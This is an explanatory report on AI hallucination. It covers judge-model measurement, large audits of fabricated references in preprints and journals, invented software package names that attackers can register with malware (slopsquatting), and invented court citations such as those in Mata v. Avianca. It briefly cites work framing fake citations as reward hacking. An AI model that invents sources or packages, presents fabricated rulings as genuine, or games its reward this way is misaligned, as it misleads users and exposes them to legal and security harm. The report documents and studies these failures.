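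The top two models also swap places, but the gaps are too small to mean much. The percentages correspond to 61 summaries per model, so GPT-4o leads by three summaries in the first column and GPT-3.5-Turbo by two in the last.

The choice between ROUGE and a judge model has a similar effect. For Mistral, ROUGE flagged 97.1% of the answers that the judge marked wrong, and the judge marked wrong 62.9% of the answers that ROUGE flagged. ROUGE therefore flagged about 1.54 times as many answers as the judge did (0.971/0.629). For Llama, the ratio was about 1.27. If the judge marked 40% of the answers as hallucinated, ROUGE would flag about 62% for Mistral and 51% for Llama.

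A judge model's errors distort low hallucination rates the most. Suppose a judge catches 90% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. If 50 of 100 summaries are hallucinated, it flags 45 of them and 2.5 of the others, so the measured rate is 47.5%, close to the true rate. If only 4 are hallucinated, it flags 3.6 of them and 4.8 of the others, so the measured rate is 8.4%, more than twice the true rate. A model that hallucinates half as often, with a true rate of 2%, would get a measured rate of 6.7%, which is only about a fifth lower.

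## Invented references, court citations and software packages in use

Careful readers rarely disagree about whether an article exists, though they can disagree about whether a summary of it is faithful. Bibliographic databases list published papers, and package registries list software that programmers can install. Researchers can use these records to count fabrications in published documents, whereas benchmarks only count errors in answers to test questions.

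### 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count so far, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three sites where researchers post work before peer review (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The researchers check only whether a work with the cited title exists. A program extracts the title from each reference and searches for similar titles in an index built from two large databases. This search finds a match for 95.1% of references. GPT-4o-mini then discards any remaining references that don't look academic and corrects titles that the program extracted badly. After another search, 1.54% still have no match. The researchers look these up on Google Scholar and accept a reference if there is a clear match, or if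 several papers cite a work with the same title. They call the remainder unmatched.

An unmatched reference isn't necessarily a hallucination. Some have formatting errors, and others cite works that the databases don't cover. People also cited nonexistent papers before language models did, as Tay (2025) points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, which discusses one such "ghost reference" with 43 citations on Google Scholar.

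Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate the overall rate of hallucination instead of classifying individual references. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they treat that earlier share as the normal level of error and count only the excess. If 0.5% of references had no match in 2021 and 0.9% had none in 2025, the estimated hallucination rate for 2025 would be 0.4% of references, but the method couldn't identify which four of every nine unmatched references were hallucinated.

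These are the estimates for August 2025, the last month with data:

| Archive | Hallucinated share of references | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated citations, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a random tenth of recent papers. The figure of 8,140 must have been scaled up from the sample to the whole archive, because 0.27% of the sampled references would be only about 800 a month.

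Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative. Their test misses references with real titles and invented authors, as well as invented titles that several papers have already copied. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent publications that papers already cite, so as fabrications spread, the test will probably miss more of them.

On the other hand, the excess also includes any other kind of unmatched reference that became more common after 2022. The best evidence that language models are responsible is that the excess is larger in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance. Across arXiv subfields, the correlation between the excess and estimated AI use is 0.44, so estimated AI use accounts for about 19% of the variation in the excess.

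A separate audit found the same trend but much lower levels. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet*. One paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent paper in 2023, one in 458 did in 2025, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the archive. Even 2 points is one paper in 50, about nine times the *Lancet* figure for 2025. Topaz and colleagues used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences, so they may have missed some fabrications that Zhao and colleagues counted. The excess may also contain many ordinary errors. The trend is therefore much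 more certain than the total of 146,932.

Most affected papers contain only a few suspicious references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues think models return a mix of real and invented papers, and authors cite some of them without checking.

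### Famous authors of papers that don't exist

Zhao and colleagues also found that the names on hallucinated references in arXiv papers were 22.2% less likely than those on real references to match any known researcher. The researchers who did match had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named on real references from the same month and field. Hallucinated references therefore give extra credit to scholars who are already prominent.

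Co-occurrence would predict this pattern. A leading researcher's name appears in many documents about the field, so a model that fills in an author by association with the topic will often choose a leading researcher. But a general preference for famous names would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare equally famous scholars and check whether models credit those whose names appear most often with the paper's topic.

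The audit can't support this comparison. To avoid confusing people who share a name, Zhao and colleagues credit a researcher only if the citing paper is close in content to that researcher's own work, so every credited researcher is associated with the topic. Zhao and colleagues also did not count names in any training corpus.

Human checking may also exaggerate the pattern. An author checking a draft may be more suspicious of a paper by a stranger than of one by a leading figure in the field. The fabricated references that survive would then name well-known researchers more often than those that models originally produce.

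The real references in the affected papers also favour prominent scholars more than references in similar papers do. If models suggested many of those references too, as Zhao and colleagues suspect, then models tend to cite prominent authors whether or not the paper exists. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports that models tend to cite older work, even among papers from before 2024, which were well within their training period. Older papers have had more time to be mentioned, so this also fits a tendency to cite whatever appears often in the corpus. That tendency could explain whose name a model puts on an invented paper, but not why the model invents a paper instead of citing a real one by the same person.

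### Better models and more fake references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the references were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the test on newer models, using Walters and Wilder's prompts. Invented references were rare with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, but some other models still produced them.

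The finding about invented references was one of 50 published findings about language models that Queen and Zou retested on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend line for each finding and called the finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by 30 September 2026. The finding about references could therefore expire with up to 11% of references still fake. The best models have a much lower rate, which Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes as at or near zero. Queen and Zou classify two related findings, about invented package names and errors in niche subjects, as weakened but still present.

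The improvement is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's theory, which gives no statistical reason for models to invent references that appear more than once in the corpus. It is also compatible with the rise that the audits found. Zhao and colleagues' data ends in August 2025, more than a year before the date Queen and Zou use for their verdicts. Papers take months to write and publish, so those counted in the early-2026 *Lancet* figures mostly rely on models from 2025 or earlier. In HalluHard, two models from late 2025 still often cited wrong or nonexistent sources when they couldn't search the web. Some people also keep using old or small models after better ones come out.

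The total number of fake references also depends on how many people use chatbots. Suppose 1,000 researchers each take ten references from a chatbot and 55% are fake, for a total of 5,500 fakes. If 100,000 researchers later do the same with a model that invents only 6%, there will be 60,000 fakes, about eleven times as many, even though the rate has fallen by nearly nine-tenths.

The author is the first person who could catch a fake reference. On arXiv, authors who cited hallucinated works had 62% fewer earlier publications than those who wrote comparable papers, and hallucinated references were more common in papers by small teams. Less experienced researchers know the literature less well, so they may find it harder to recognise a paper that doesn't exist. Later checks don't catch most of the remaining fakes. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations get through arXiv's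 moderation. When they traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to the journals that later published them, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

People also use models for tasks the 2023 prompts don't cover. After a company found suspicious references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the conference's board told Fortune (2026) that some authors may have given a model a partial description of a citation and asked it for a formatted entry. In such cases the source may be real even though the reference is wrong.

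If better models are enough to solve the problem, the rate of fake references should fall in papers written from late 2026 onwards, which neither audit covers.

### Package names that attackers can register

Programmers install software packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can upload malicious software under it and wait for someone to follow the model's suggestion. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

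The best-known study of invented package names, by Spracklen and colleagues, tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. The models wrote 576,000 pieces of code and invented 205,474 different package names. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, April 2026) tested five newer models on the same questions and found that they invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was now level with the commercial ones, but none beat the best model in the original study, GPT-4 Turbo (3.59%). GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response (2.2%), because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the questions. Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating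 Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion weights, and found that they invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Giving them retrieved information lowered this to 11.5%.

Even with a complete register, it isn't always obvious what counts as an invented package. Python programs load the package PyYAML under the name "yaml", for example, so a checker that looks only for registered package names can mistake correct code for a fabrication. Churilov's earlier versions made this mistake and relied on outdated lists of packages. Correcting these problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* found that its average would have risen from 24.7% to 32.3% if it had not excluded modules that come with Python. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts real packages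 as invented if they were registered after the model's training data ends.

Invented package names provide some evidence for word association. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, 54 of which were one character away from a registered name. Churilov suggests that tutorials often call a package by an informal name, and that models extend naming patterns too far. For example, "@ember/service" is part of a larger package called Ember, but programmers can't install it separately. A model may have learned such a name from text about the task, even though it isn't the name of a package. This would fit the finding by Ravichander and colleagues that many invented package names appear in a corpus. The explanation is plausible, but Churilov did not search a corpus to check it.

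Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 names that the models invented, and at least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public for six months, but this had no detectable effect on registrations. These figures show that the danger is real, but not how many programmers have installed a malicious package because a model suggested it.

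### Laws and court rulings

Legal citations are harder to check than academic ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found legal citations unverifiable nearly a hundred times as often as academic ones. The paper doesn't count unverifiable citations as fabricated, so its fabrication rate for legal questions, 17.9% when the prompt didn't ask for citations, may be too low.

Most incorrect legal citations may refer to real laws. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 350 questions and classified the 5,140 numbered legal rules they cited. Of these, 53.2% were the right rule, 45.2% were real but didn't support the claim, and 1.6% did not exist. Checking citations against a register of laws would therefore catch only about one in 29 of the incorrect ones. Some of the others may still be guesses, because a made-up number can easily match a real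 law on another subject. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for a Nemotron model with 49 billion weights.

Specialised tools for lawyers use retrieval-augmented generation, but they still hallucinate. Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for these tools, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those rates are for older tools and may not apply to current ones.

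Lawyers have also cited invented rulings in court. In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, two New York lawyers representing a passenger who was suing an airline used ChatGPT for their research. Their submission cited at least six nonexistent rulings, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the court questioned these, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The invented titles contain the names of real airlines, but this is only weak evidence that word association caused the fabrication, because any believable ruling on the subject would name an airline.

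Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a worldwide database of decisions like this one. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, about twice the 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported in late December. About 90% of those 712 decisions dated from 2025. The database mainly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It does not try to cover every fake citation in court filings, so its growth depends both on how often the problem occurs and on how often judges notice and mention it.

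Counts for the same country can differ because of such rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by 28 October 2026. In November, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases from 2026 in published judgments from England and Wales, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). That count includes other problems, such as a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot to write an emotional victim statement. In one case, a $21 million dispute, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

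Cases like these have consequences that a benchmark can't measure. Lawyers have had to pay fines, and a New York judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) warned that invented rulings waste the other side's time and money and may harm the reputations of the judges named in them. But Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers whose filings contain hallucinations still win because they were right on the merits.

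In medicine, the consequences are harder to trace. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers in the *Lancet* audit, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Clinical guidelines often rely on reviews, but the audit doesn't identify any patients harmed by the fabricated references. Publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers.

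### Corrected errors and unknown attempts

Audits of published text miss fabrications that someone removed before publication. For example, ICLR, another large AI conference, screened its 2026 submissions and rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference before normal peer review. Meiklejohn reports in *Science at LLM Speed* that the automatic screening also flagged some real references, including ones with translated titles, so at least three people reviewed each confirmed case.

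Audits also rarely show which model produced an error. Zhao and colleagues can estimate from a paper's wording whether its authors used a language model, but not which one. Most of the court cases don't identify the model either, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). These records therefore can't show how many of the fabrications came from models that people could already have replaced with better ones.

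The number of references the models generated is also unknown. Suppose an audit finds 1,000 fake references in print, and authors had removed another 1,000 before publication. The models could have generated 10,000 references, of which 20% were fake, or a million, of which 0.2% were fake. The audit would find the same number of fakes in both cases, even though the fabrication rates differ by a factor of 100.
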